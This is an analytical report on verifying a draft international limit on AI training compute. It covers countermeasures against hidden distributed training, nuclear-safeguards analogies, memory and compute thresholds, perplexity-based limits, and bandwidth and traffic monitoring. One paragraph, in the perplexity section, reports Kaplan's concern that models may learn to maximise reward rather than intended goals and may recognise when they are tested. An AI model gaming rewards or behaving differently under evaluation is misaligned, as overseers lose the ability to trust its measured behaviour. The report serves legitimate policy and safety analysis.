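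The missing definition affects the ratings. Rahman rates whistleblowing High against non-state actors because a network of hundreds of sites needs a large staff, any of whom might report it. The two-site run that he prices at $1.6 million might need only a few people who trust one another. A large company and a few friends are both non-state actors, but whistleblowing would probably work much better against the company.

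Rahman defines burden as the burden on society, specifically on parties not conducting distributed training. This leaves out people who conduct it lawfully, such as volunteers training a small model below the draft treaty's limits, although measures aimed at small sites could well affect them first. The burden column also combines money, paperwork and intrusion. Filling in a form about one's chips and admitting foreign inspectors at short notice both get a Low, though they are different kinds of burden.

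The oddest entry is the High effectiveness rating for bandwidth caps. In the main text, Rahman calls caps likely ineffective because a determined developer could evade them too easily. The two statements are compatible only because he rates each measure's effectiveness "if implemented". He estimates that a cap that held an evader to 10 megabits a second would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run about ninetyfold, from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Few companies could pay that. But Rahman recommends against caps because he doubts that any government could keep evaders off faster lines, which cost almost nothing compared with the chips.

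The same condition helps some of the recommended measures more than others. A whistleblower programme needs no new hardware, and Rahman expects it to work immediately against chips already in use. Location verification needs chips that can answer a timing check, which he says current hardware cannot do without suitable firmware. Both measures are rated High, even though a whistleblower programme could start soon after a law passed and location verification would have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. Rahman also gives the registry and the location checks a single combined rating, so readers cannot tell from it what a registry could achieve in the meantime.

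### The order that the ratings support

One measure clearly beats another if it does at least as well on all three ratings and better on at least one. The six measures form 15 pairs. Eight pairs have a clear winner, one is a tie (the memory threshold and inspections), and the result for the other six depends on how much each rating matters.

| Measure | Clearly beats | Cannot be ordered against |
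|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | Memory threshold, inspections, bandwidth caps, traffic monitoring | Whistleblowers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Bandwidth caps, traffic monitoring | Chip registry, memory threshold, inspections |
| Memory threshold | Traffic monitoring | Whistleblowers, bandwidth caps |
| Challenge inspections | Traffic monitoring | Whistleblowers, bandwidth caps |
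| Bandwidth caps | None | Memory threshold, inspections, traffic monitoring |
| Traffic monitoring | None | Bandwidth caps |

So the ratings produce only a partial order. Nothing beats the chip registry or whistleblowing, and neither of them beats the other. They tie against non-state actors, the registry does better against states (Medium against Low), and whistleblowing is less of a burden (Very low against Low). If a government gave the columns weights *w*, the registry would come first when

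*w*_state × (Medium − Low) > *w*_burden × (Low − Very low)

and whistleblowing would come first when the inequality ran the other way. Nothing in the ratings fixes the weights or the size of the steps. A regulator worried only about companies could ignore the state column, and whistleblowing would then beat every other measure. A defence ministry that cared nothing for burden would put the registry first, and would have to rank whistleblowing level with bandwidth caps, which Rahman rejects.

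The highest rating against states is Medium, which the registry, the memory threshold and inspections receive. Rahman recommends every measure whose burden is Low or Very low, regardless of its rating against states. He recommends whistleblowing, for example, though he rates it Low against states, so a "Yes" in the last column doesn't mean that the measure would catch a government.

A measure that rates worse than another may still be worth having, because it can strengthen other measures, which separate ratings cannot take into account. Rahman estimates that the memory threshold would make an evader run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give informants and inspectors more sites to find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an April post summarising the same research, presents the measures as a package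 and does not rate them individually. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) selects a mechanism if it plausibly meets the standards for robustness, confidentiality and cost by itself, or if it strengthens another mechanism that does.

### What Rahman did not rate

Attestation has no rating, presumably because Rahman's evader uses undeclared chips and attestation reports on the work of known machines. The missing rating is a serious gap when assessing a treaty as a whole, because attestation would be the main technical check on banned work at declared data centres and on jobs split between cloud providers.

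The training thresholds have no rating either. Yet by Rahman's estimates, raising the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^26 would make a violation more than two thousand times as expensive, though the cheaper violation also produces a much weaker model. None of the six measures would change the price nearly as much. The ratings are not tied to a specific threshold, though a measure that works well against a $3.8 billion network might miss the $1.6 million one.

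Rahman also counts financial and other intelligence work among the most effective countermeasures, but he rates only one part of it, challenge inspections.

### What a fuller comparison would measure

A better ranking would replace the adjectives with quantities others can check, such as the number of evasion routes each measure closes. Rahman's ratings cover only one route, a network of many small sites. A measure that does nothing against this route might be the best defence against another, as attestation might be against banned work on declared chips.

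The cost multiplier is how many times more an evader must spend once a measure is in force. Estimates are already available for two of the measures. For a bandwidth cap, the multiplier is about 90 if the cap holds at 10 megabits a second and about 4 at 30 megabits. For the memory threshold, Rahman's paper gives about 1.5 for a 10^25 run, while in MIRI's earlier post the cost of a frontier-scale run nearly doubles. The strict cap scores far higher than the memory threshold on the multiplier alone, so the multiplier is of little use without an estimate of whether anyone could enforce the measure.

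Measures that expose evaders need a different number, the chance of detection before the run is finished. This chance depends heavily on the size of the network. Suppose that each hidden site has one chance in a thousand of exposure each month, independently of the others. (Nobody has measured the real figure.) The chance of exposing at least one of *N* sites over *m* months is

P = 1 − 0.999^(*N* × *m*)

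Over two years, this comes to about 5 percent for the 2 sites in Rahman's configuration for 10^24 FLOP, 56 percent for the 34 sites in the 10^25 FLOP configuration, and almost certainty for the 625 sites in the configuration for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. The same whistleblower programme could therefore deserve a rating of Very low, Medium or High, depending on which training run it is meant to catch. The speed of detection would not matter for measures that prevent a violation outright. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of tamper-proof chips locked to permitted uses.

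Estimating how many years each measure would take to deploy would show when the condition "if implemented" could be met. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable", for which working prototypes or products exist, to "speculative", for ideas with no clear way to build them. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. For meters built into chips to count their operations, he cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years before enough chips have them. That is five and a half to eight years in total, while Rahman's longest hidden run takes about two years, so an evader who started on the treaty's first day could finish long before the meters were common.

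Burden is probably the easiest column to replace with a number, since regulators could count the parties who would have to register. Rahman considers kinds of equipment to argue that the memory threshold would spare most ordinary users, but he does not estimate how many owners it would cover. A count might also separate measures that now share a rating. For example, a register of every AI chip would cover more owners than a cluster threshold, which applies only to those who own many chips.

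### How nuclear inspectors rank their measures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, chooses among measures using a method called acquisition path analysis. It starts with the routes a violator could take and then looks for measures to cover them. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) traces such analyses to the 1980s. By the end of 2022, the agency had drawn up inspection plans on this basis for 133 states, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

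The analysts first gather what they know about a state's nuclear industry, then map the technically plausible paths to weapons material, assess each step and estimate how long each path would take, as Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014) describe in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*. A path is plausible if it could produce a "significant quantity" of material within five years, according to Bytchkov and Cooley in *IAEA Safeguards System*. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The analysts do not judge whether the state intends to take any of the paths.

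The IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another secret site. For each of these four steps, the inspectors look for measures that could detect it, preferably more than one so that they can compare costs. A step gets higher priority if it is close to weapons material, if the state has the skills for it, if the agency can detect it effectively, or if several paths run through it.

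In its rules for inspecting declared facilities, the agency also defines a low probability of detection as 20 percent, a medium one as 50 percent and a high one as 90 percent. Detection must come within one month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon, three months for the same kind of material if it is irradiated, and a year for material that needs much more processing.

Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, turn the method into mathematics. They score each step from 0 (very attractive to the violator) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, take the average, and add up the averages along the path. Paths with low totals are the most tempting. If β is the probability that a given measure misses its step, the probability of getting through the whole path unseen is the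 product

β_path = β_1 × β_2 × … × β_n

They then treat the choice as a game between the state and the inspectors. A state that breaks the rules gains *d* if it succeeds and loses *b* if the inspectors catch it, so its expected payoff is

*d* × β_path − *b* × (1 − β_path)

If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, those who obey the rules neither gain nor lose anything. Cheaters can then expect to lose on average whenever the probability of detection is greater than *d* / (*d* + *b*), where *d* is the gain from cheating successfully and *b* is the loss from getting caught. A detection probability just over 50 percent is enough to deter cheating if the gain equals the loss, but it must be more than 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss.

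### What carries over to computing power

Much of this structure fits a limit on training. Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run, for instance, needs 544 chips at 34 sites. The evader has to get the chips without leaving a record, install them, and keep them running for up to two years. A registry could reveal the purchase, and informants and inspectors could find the sites. Suppose each of these three measures has a 50 percent chance of detecting the evader, which the IAEA calls medium. If the chances are independent, the evader gets past all three one time in eight, so the probability of detection is 87.5 percent, close to what the IAEA calls high. Several middling measures could therefore add up to a strong system, as Rahman hopes when he recommends combining them.

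Multiplying the probabilities is much less reliable against a state. A government that protects a hidden programme can falsify the registry, intimidate informants and delay inspectors, so the three measures may well fail together. In the worst case, anything that defeats one measure defeats them all, and the combined probability stays at 50 percent. A proper analysis would have to treat companies and states separately and, for states, estimate how much each measure depends on the host government's cooperation. The IAEA's method is of little use for companies because it treats the state as the potential violator.

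Researchers have already tried applying the method to a different kind of treaty. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in Ispra, Italy, in November 2014, in which participants looked for ways to cheat on an imaginary treaty. The treaty capped the arsenals of two nuclear-armed states and limited each to 500 deployed warheads. Participants could map cheating paths and compare them by difficulty, time and chance of detection, much as the IAEA does. Cost mattered less, because a nuclear-armed state has already paid for most of what it would need. The same may be true of a government with large data centres, which would make the cost multiplier a better guide to companies than to states.

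The exercise also exposed problems that a limit on training would face. The IAEA can organise its work around a significant quantity, but nobody had agreed on one for warheads. One extra warhead might not threaten anyone, yet finding it could be a sign of larger-scale cheating. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest setting one quantity for detection and another for strategic danger. For computing power, the detection quantity might be a single unregistered cluster, and the dangerous quantity might be a finished model above the limit. The dangerous quantity would need frequent revision as algorithms improve.

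Lawful activity could also hide cheating. In one path from the exercise, a state loads declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, raising its deployed total from 500 to 660 without using any undeclared items. Similarly, a data centre that is allowed to run existing models already has the chips, staff and electricity for a banned training run.

The IAEA's experience also gives reason not to expect too much objectivity. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that the results depend on each team's judgement of what a state could do and how fast. The plans are internal documents that even the state concerned cannot see, and the agency still had to set performance targets for its inspections. The IAEA (2018) listed working out detection probabilities, and how often and how thoroughly to inspect, among its top research priorities. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes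 a software tool that now helps teams set such targets in a standard way and calculates the minimum inspections needed to meet them, but the tool arrived some four decades after the agency began analysing paths.

Undeclared sites remain the hardest part. Listner and colleagues call the probability of detecting them an unsolved problem and suggest several ways to estimate it. The simplest is to assume that a full set of measures works as well on undeclared facilities as on declared ones, which gives 90 percent. If only half the measures are in place, the figure is halved. They admit that this is almost impossible to validate. An estimate based on past cases would be better grounded, but few violations are known. Every site in the network that Rahman describes is undeclared, whereas nuclear inspection also covers large declared facilities, where the agency can measure its own performance.

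## What do compute and memory thresholds close, and who must register?

A registration threshold determines which chips inspectors will routinely check. President Biden's executive order and the first version of the draft treaty both based the threshold on a cluster's computing speed. Rahman argues that speed alone is a poor measure, because the chips best suited to a hidden network are often fairly slow but have a lot of memory, so an evader could keep dozens of them at each site without registering any. He proposes adding a memory threshold. This would close the gap, but for a narrower range of training runs than he suggests in his summary, and some owners he expects to be exempt would have to register.

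### Why memory matters

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the chips must store each weight along with its gradient and the running averages that the training software uses to calculate how much to change it. In Rahman's configurations, training takes 14 to 16 bytes per parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, even if its chips are no faster.

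An evader wants the larger model because the best size grows with the amount of compute. A common rule of thumb, drawn from the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, is 20 tokens of training data per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a well-balanced run with *N* parameters uses

*C* = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

and the best size is *N* = √(*C* / 120). That comes to 91 billion parameters for 10^24 FLOP, 289 billion for 10^25 and 913 billion for 10^26. Sixteen H100s therefore have almost exactly the memory for a well-balanced model at the draft treaty's limit. At ten times the limit, they can hold less than a third of the ideal size.

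If only speed counts, an evader can make up much of the difference by choosing other chips. For each chip, the table compares the largest set an owner could leave unregistered under the speed limit alone with the largest set when memory also counts. The speed-only figures are Rahman's, and the others are derived from them.

| Chip | Speed limit only: chips | Memory (gigabytes) | Both limits: chips | Speed of the smaller set (H100-equivalents) |
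|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 gigabytes) | 50 | 4,000 | 16 | 5.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Google TPU v4 | 57 | 1,824 | 40 | 11.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 | 16 | 16.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 | 17 | 15.8 |

The A100, the H100's predecessor, is the extreme case. Fifty of them stay just under the speed limit and hold a model of about 250 billion parameters. Each costs $7,000, against $25,000 for an H100. But A100s lack the 8-bit floating-point mode that H100s run at twice their 16-bit speed, so an A100 site does about half as much work as an H100 site that counts as equally fast under the limit. That is presumably why Rahman's cheapest configurations for several medium-sized runs use the GH200, which has the H100's speed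 and up to 144 gigabytes of memory.

### What the memory limit would change

Under Rahman's amendment, owners must register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. Scher and colleagues have since added this either-or threshold to the treaty's definition of a covered chip cluster, but their appendix on locating chips still defines them by computing capacity alone.

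The draft already treated small sites that worked together over a network as one cluster, so distributed training was illegal before the amendment. But MIRI explains that violations were hard to prove, because if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that the chips were part of anything larger. With a memory limit, 50 unregistered A100s in a building are a violation whatever the owner says they were for.

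According to Rahman, the largest model that fits on an unregistered site shrinks from 240 billion parameters (250 billion in his table of configurations) to about 91 billion. He therefore estimates that a model of the same quality would need five times as many sites and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost 50 percent more. MIRI estimates that the cost nearly doubles, but for a frontier-scale run of unstated size.

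The fivefold increase in sites and the 50 percent increase in cost are roughly consistent only if the evader has been using A100s. Each site would then shrink from 50 chips to 16, so five times as many sites would hold 1.6 times as many chips and cost about 60 percent more. But Rahman's cheapest 10^25 configuration uses 16 GH200s per site. The amendment would allow eight, so five times as many sites would need 2.5 times as many chips. If the evader instead switched to sites of 16 H100s, at about $807,000 per site at Rahman's prices, spending 50 percent more than the original $31 million would buy about 57 sites, or 1.7 times the original 34. The fivefold figure therefore probably applies to a different run, or to a stricter standard of quality, than the 50 percent figure does.

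Rahman lists the cheapest set-up for seven sizes of run, and the amendment would not change three of them because they already use sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes: the 10^24 run for $1.6 million, the run the size of GPT-5 for $2.3 billion and the 10^26 run for $3.8 billion. It affects only the four in between, from the size of DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) to that of Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25). This follows from the formula for the best model size, which gives 91 billion parameters at 10^24 even without a memory limit. At 10^26 the best model is too large for even 50 A100s to hold, so the evader has to split it between sites with or without the limit.

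This is a weakness in a treaty whose ban starts at 10^24, because the amendment doesn't make it more expensive to break the ban by a small margin. The amendment mainly hinders a company with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that wants a much better model than the treaty allows. For such a company, the number of sites probably matters more than the money. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed each month, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that somebody discovers at least one site over two years rises from 56 percent with the original 34 sites to about 75 percent with 57 and 98 percent with 170.

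Rahman rates the memory limit Medium against both companies and states but gives no separate argument for states. The rating for states seems generous, because a government that protects its own programme doesn't need to keep each site under 1,280 gigabytes. It can put thousands of chips in one military building and refuse entry. The limit would help only once foreign inspectors were inside, by making it easier for them to show a violation.

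Common training software can also weaken the limit by moving some of the stored averages into the host computer's ordinary memory, which the definition does not count. This slows training, but Rahman's published configurations do not show by how much. If the slowdown were small, a site of 16 H100s could train a model well above 91 billion parameters.

### Which owners would have to register

Rahman calls the extra burden minimal. He says workstations with four to eight graphics processors, standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes, rented cloud machines and rendering farms would stay well below the limit. By his account, only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", would have to register. The 4,000 must be a slip, because the limit he proposes is 1,280 gigabytes, which 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each already exceed. The 4,000 figure is the memory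 of the site with 50 A100s.

The 640-gigabyte server is from the H100 generation, and memory per chip has more than doubled since. At 192 gigabytes per chip, seven chips are enough to cross the threshold. The following figures for typical machines come from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Equipment | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Registers on speed? | Registers on memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
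| One server, 8 Nvidia H100 | 8 | 640 | No | No |
| One server, 8 Nvidia H200 | 8 | 1,128 | No | No |
| One server, 8 AMD MI300X | 10.6 | 1,536 | No | Yes |
| One server, 8 Nvidia B200 | About 18 | About 1,440 | Yes | Yes |
| One server, 8 Nvidia B300 | About 18 | Over 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two servers, 16 Nvidia H200 | 16 | 2,256 | No | Yes |
| Three servers, 24 Nvidia A100 | 7.6 | 1,920 | No | Yes |

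Under the amendment, a company that bought a single MI300X server would have to register it because of its memory. The owner of a single Nvidia B200 or B300 server would have to register even without the amendment. The threshold therefore no longer separates data centres from companies that own one ordinary server.

Many of the owners the amendment adds, such as a university department with three A100 servers, would have older equipment. At Rahman's prices, 17 A100s cost $119,000, less than a quarter of the $500,000 that was supposed to keep the rule from covering private individuals. The definition also counts all chips at one site together and does not mention ownership, so several tenants of one building could form a covered cluster even if each had only one server.

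Who must register also depends on what counts as memory. Rahman refers to high-bandwidth memory, the costly stacked kind in specialised AI chips, and exempts rendering farms because their graphics cards use a cheaper kind. The treaty text uses the term "accelerator memory", which seems to include both. On that reading, 54 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each would need registering. Some desktop computers share one pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor. Apple has sold one with 512 gigabytes, and three of them in an office would exceed the limit if shared memory counted, although they are far slower than 16 H100s.

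Rahman's narrower wording would avoid these results but would reopen part of the gap. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, has 96 gigabytes of the cheaper memory, more than an H100, and an evader could fill a site with such cards up to the speed limit. Volunteers trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards, which shows that this kind of hardware can train AI models. The drafters leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, and an annex on memory would be just as necessary.

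Nobody seems to have counted the clusters above the threshold. Scher and colleagues plot how quickly authorities might find them, but they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which has a few very large values and many small ones. They fitted this distribution to data on AI supercomputers. It makes the number of clusters larger than *x* proportional to *x*^(−α). If α were 1, to take an illustrative value, there would be 625 times as many clusters above 16 H100-equivalents as above 10,000. Most of the paperwork would then fall on small owners who held a small share of the chips. A real count would have to come from sales records, since the supercomputer data contain little information about machines this small.

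Besides registration, the draft requires owners to treat broken or surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it bans reselling their parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could compensate owners by buying the chips outright, or by offering cheap electricity to those who move them into a monitored facility. The US government might have to pay, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Owners could still run existing models on the chips, so a company that serves customers would lose less than a laboratory that experiments with the hardware.

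More owners would exceed the threshold each year even if it stayed the same. If computing speed per dollar keeps growing 1.37-fold a year, the speed that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $100,000 in 2030. If the treaty slowed hardware progress to the 6 percent a year that Rahman assumes, the price would still fall to about $370,000.

### Why 16, and how fast

Scher and colleagues set the chip threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly to fit the training thresholds and spare hobbyists. They also think that anything people can train on 16 chips in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, provided the ban on research holds, and that a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce. They acknowledge that it might have to fall to eight, which would put every standard server with H100s or newer chips at or over the threshold.

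All owners of covered clusters would have to report them on the first day. The authorities would then look for unreported clusters, starting with the largest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Authorities monitor all such clusters by | Time the smallest of them needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
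| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time when the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run. This seems deliberate. But larger clusters in the same group could finish long before the deadline. A hidden cluster of 900 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, while the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. A cluster of 90 chips would need 130 days, and its deadline falls in the second year. These gaps matter only for owners who ignore the duty to report, and the search is meant to find those owners.

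The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's own 120-day deadline, so a state that followed the appendix for its smallest clusters would be in breach from day 121. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative, but warn that these would give states more opportunity to hide chips. The appendix's slower timetable is probably more realistic. For clusters near 16 chips, Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to get more from compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations and watching the black market than from inspections.

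### How better algorithms wear the thresholds down

Both kinds of threshold lose force as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of *k* is

*t* = ln *k* / ln *r*

At *k* = 16, a single H100 can do what a full unregistered cluster can do today. At *k* = 100, a run at 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, gives the same ability as a run at the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold does today.

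| Yearly fall in compute needed | One H100 matches 16 | 10^22 FLOP matches 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under the treaty) | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold (historical estimate in the draft treaty) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 60-fold (highest estimate that Barnett reports) | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

The treaty is meant to last for decades, but even the slowest of these rates would use up both margins within 12 years. At the threefold rate, regulators would have to lower the ban threshold to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and to 4 × 10^21 after five, below the level at which monitoring now begins, to hold ability constant. They can do that with a vote, but lowering the registration threshold to match is much harder because every cut adds owners and makes the remaining clusters harder to find. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and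 say it would be wrong to try. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body that reviewed its thresholds annually could miss such a jump. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower thresholds immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days without approval from the Executive Council, which either the United States or China could block. The technical body can also test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see what capabilities a given amount of compute now produces. Pistillo and colleagues likewise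 want any compute threshold to include a way to update it.

New evidence of this erosion came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Some of the year's leading models therefore fell below the threshold in California's SB 53. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, a change McCandlish expects to affect his company more than most.

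*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online post, called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. The worry is reasonable, but 10^26 is still a hundred times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, and "less than 10^26" could mean half or a tenth of 10^26. Someone replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. An evader would also need Anthropic's methods, which the company keeps secret. The disclosure weakens the case for thresholds at the level of current law far more than for one at 10^24. It also makes the most expensive hidden networks in Rahman's cost table less relevant, because a developer with methods as good as Anthropic's might not need a $3.8 billion network to build something close to the frontier.

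### Limiting ability instead

If compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, regulators could try to limit ability directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer this if anyone could predict a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI has now proposed a compromise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures on 22 November.

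OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed the idea. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and for raising those limits as safeguards improve. It proposes perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests. Passing the first limit would depend on how well people can monitor the models.

A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a FLOP threshold because it can stay the same when algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute, the FLOP threshold has to fall. A developer can also measure perplexity during a run and stop the run at the limit. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure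 for pacing progress.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies test on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and small improvements near that value may bring large gains in ability. Perplexity also misses advances made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

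Anthropic's chief science officer concentrated on that last weakness in his reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published his own company's curve, but he thinks the measure insufficient as the basis for a limit. His figures compare the loss from initial training, which is perplexity on a logarithmic scale, with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these values for OpenAI's models:

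| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. The difference in capability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140 on the index at almost the same loss. The draft treaty's FLOP thresholds handle this better because they count the operations used for reinforcement learning as part of training.

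Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a target, and fears that a limit on initial training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score rather than do what its developers intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger initial training have tended to show less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the larger models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

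He would combine several checks: ability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors stationed at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. These checks probably describe what makes a model dangerous better than a single number does, but they are much harder to write into a treaty because rival governments would have to agree on the tests and trust whoever ran them.

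OpenAI's proposal would also be hard to enforce. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. An inspector can estimate a site's maximum FLOP from its chips and how long they have run, but measuring perplexity requires access to the model and a test text that the developer has never seen. Because it tests the model itself, a limit on ability could catch a declared developer who built a dangerous model with little compute, a case that hardware measures almost entirely miss. It would do nothing against a hidden network until somebody had found the chips.

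## Can internet and cloud monitoring reveal hidden training?

The sites in a hidden network have to exchange data through internet providers, and a developer without chips has to rent them from cloud companies. A government could order internet providers to slow everyone's connection or to search the traffic. It could also require cloud companies to check who their customers are and what kind of work they run.

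### Slowing the connections

On a slower connection, the chips at each site wait longer for updates, so the evader needs more chips. Rahman estimates the lowest hardware cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP training run at several connection speeds. The last column divides each cost by the cost at 100 megabits a second.

| Connection (megabits a second) | Sites | Hardware cost | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
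| 10 | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 91 |
| 30 | 168 | $118.6 million | 3.9 |
| Chinese average (207 down, 47 up) | 38 | $34.3 million | 1.1 |
| US average (310 down, 57 up) | 34 | $30.7 million | 1.0 |
| 100 | 34 | $30.7 million | 1.0 |
| 300 | 23 | $18.6 million | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 16 | $12.9 million | 0.4 |

The multiplier of 91 is much less reliable than the others. At 10 megabits, Rahman's cheapest configuration splits each copy of the model between two sites, and his numbers imply that the chips then run at less than half a percent of their theoretical speed, against almost 40 percent at 100 megabits. An evader would probably compress the updates further or exchange them less often, and Rahman thinks training would remain workable that way. The configuration also produces a better model, and adjusting compute for quality lowers the multiplier to about 61.

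Enforcing a cap would be the hard part because it would have to cover every household and firm. Sixteen chips fit in an ordinary building, so an evader could place its sites among homes. A cap of 10 megabits per second would cut the average American connection's download speed by 97 percent and its upload speed by 82 percent.

A cap on uploads alone would be less disruptive than a cap in both directions, because households could still stream films. In Rahman's configurations, the time for an exchange seems to be the upload time plus the download time. If so, a 10-megabit upload cap with normal American download speeds would slow an evader about as much as a 19-megabit cap in both directions. But firms that send large files would ask for exemptions, and an evader could set up a firm to get one.

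The evader would also have a strong reason to get around the cap. Moving from 100-megabit to gigabit lines would save almost $18 million across its 34 sites, each of which holds about $900,000 of hardware. A cap would achieve very little against a state, because the government that imposed it could exempt its own laboratories.

Bandwidth caps make more sense at data centres already known to inspectors. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth to make its model weights harder to steal. In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the company Lucid Computing proposes restricting traffic at the edge of each group of chips to a level that is enough for serving a model but too low for efficient joint training. This would not affect the public, but it would miss undeclared sites. Bandwidth limits built into the chips themselves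 do not exist yet.

### Searching the traffic

Internet providers could look for the data exchanges between sites instead of limiting speeds. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, so they would have to rely on its volume, timing and destinations. Rahman estimates that each site in a 10^25 FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed in both the United States and China. He argues that an evader with spare capacity could disguise the traffic pattern without slowing the training.

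The comparison with household speeds makes evasion look somewhat easier than it is. A line sending 40 megabits a second around the clock would send about 13 terabytes a month, which very few homes do. A site in an office or workshop would stand out less, since businesses back up data and serve video.

The number of innocent connections is a bigger problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 million of them, and a detector catches 90 percent of hidden sites but wrongly flags one innocent connection in a thousand. It would flag about 31 of the 34 hidden sites and 100,000 innocent connections, so inspectors would have to check more than 3,000 connections for each hidden site they found.

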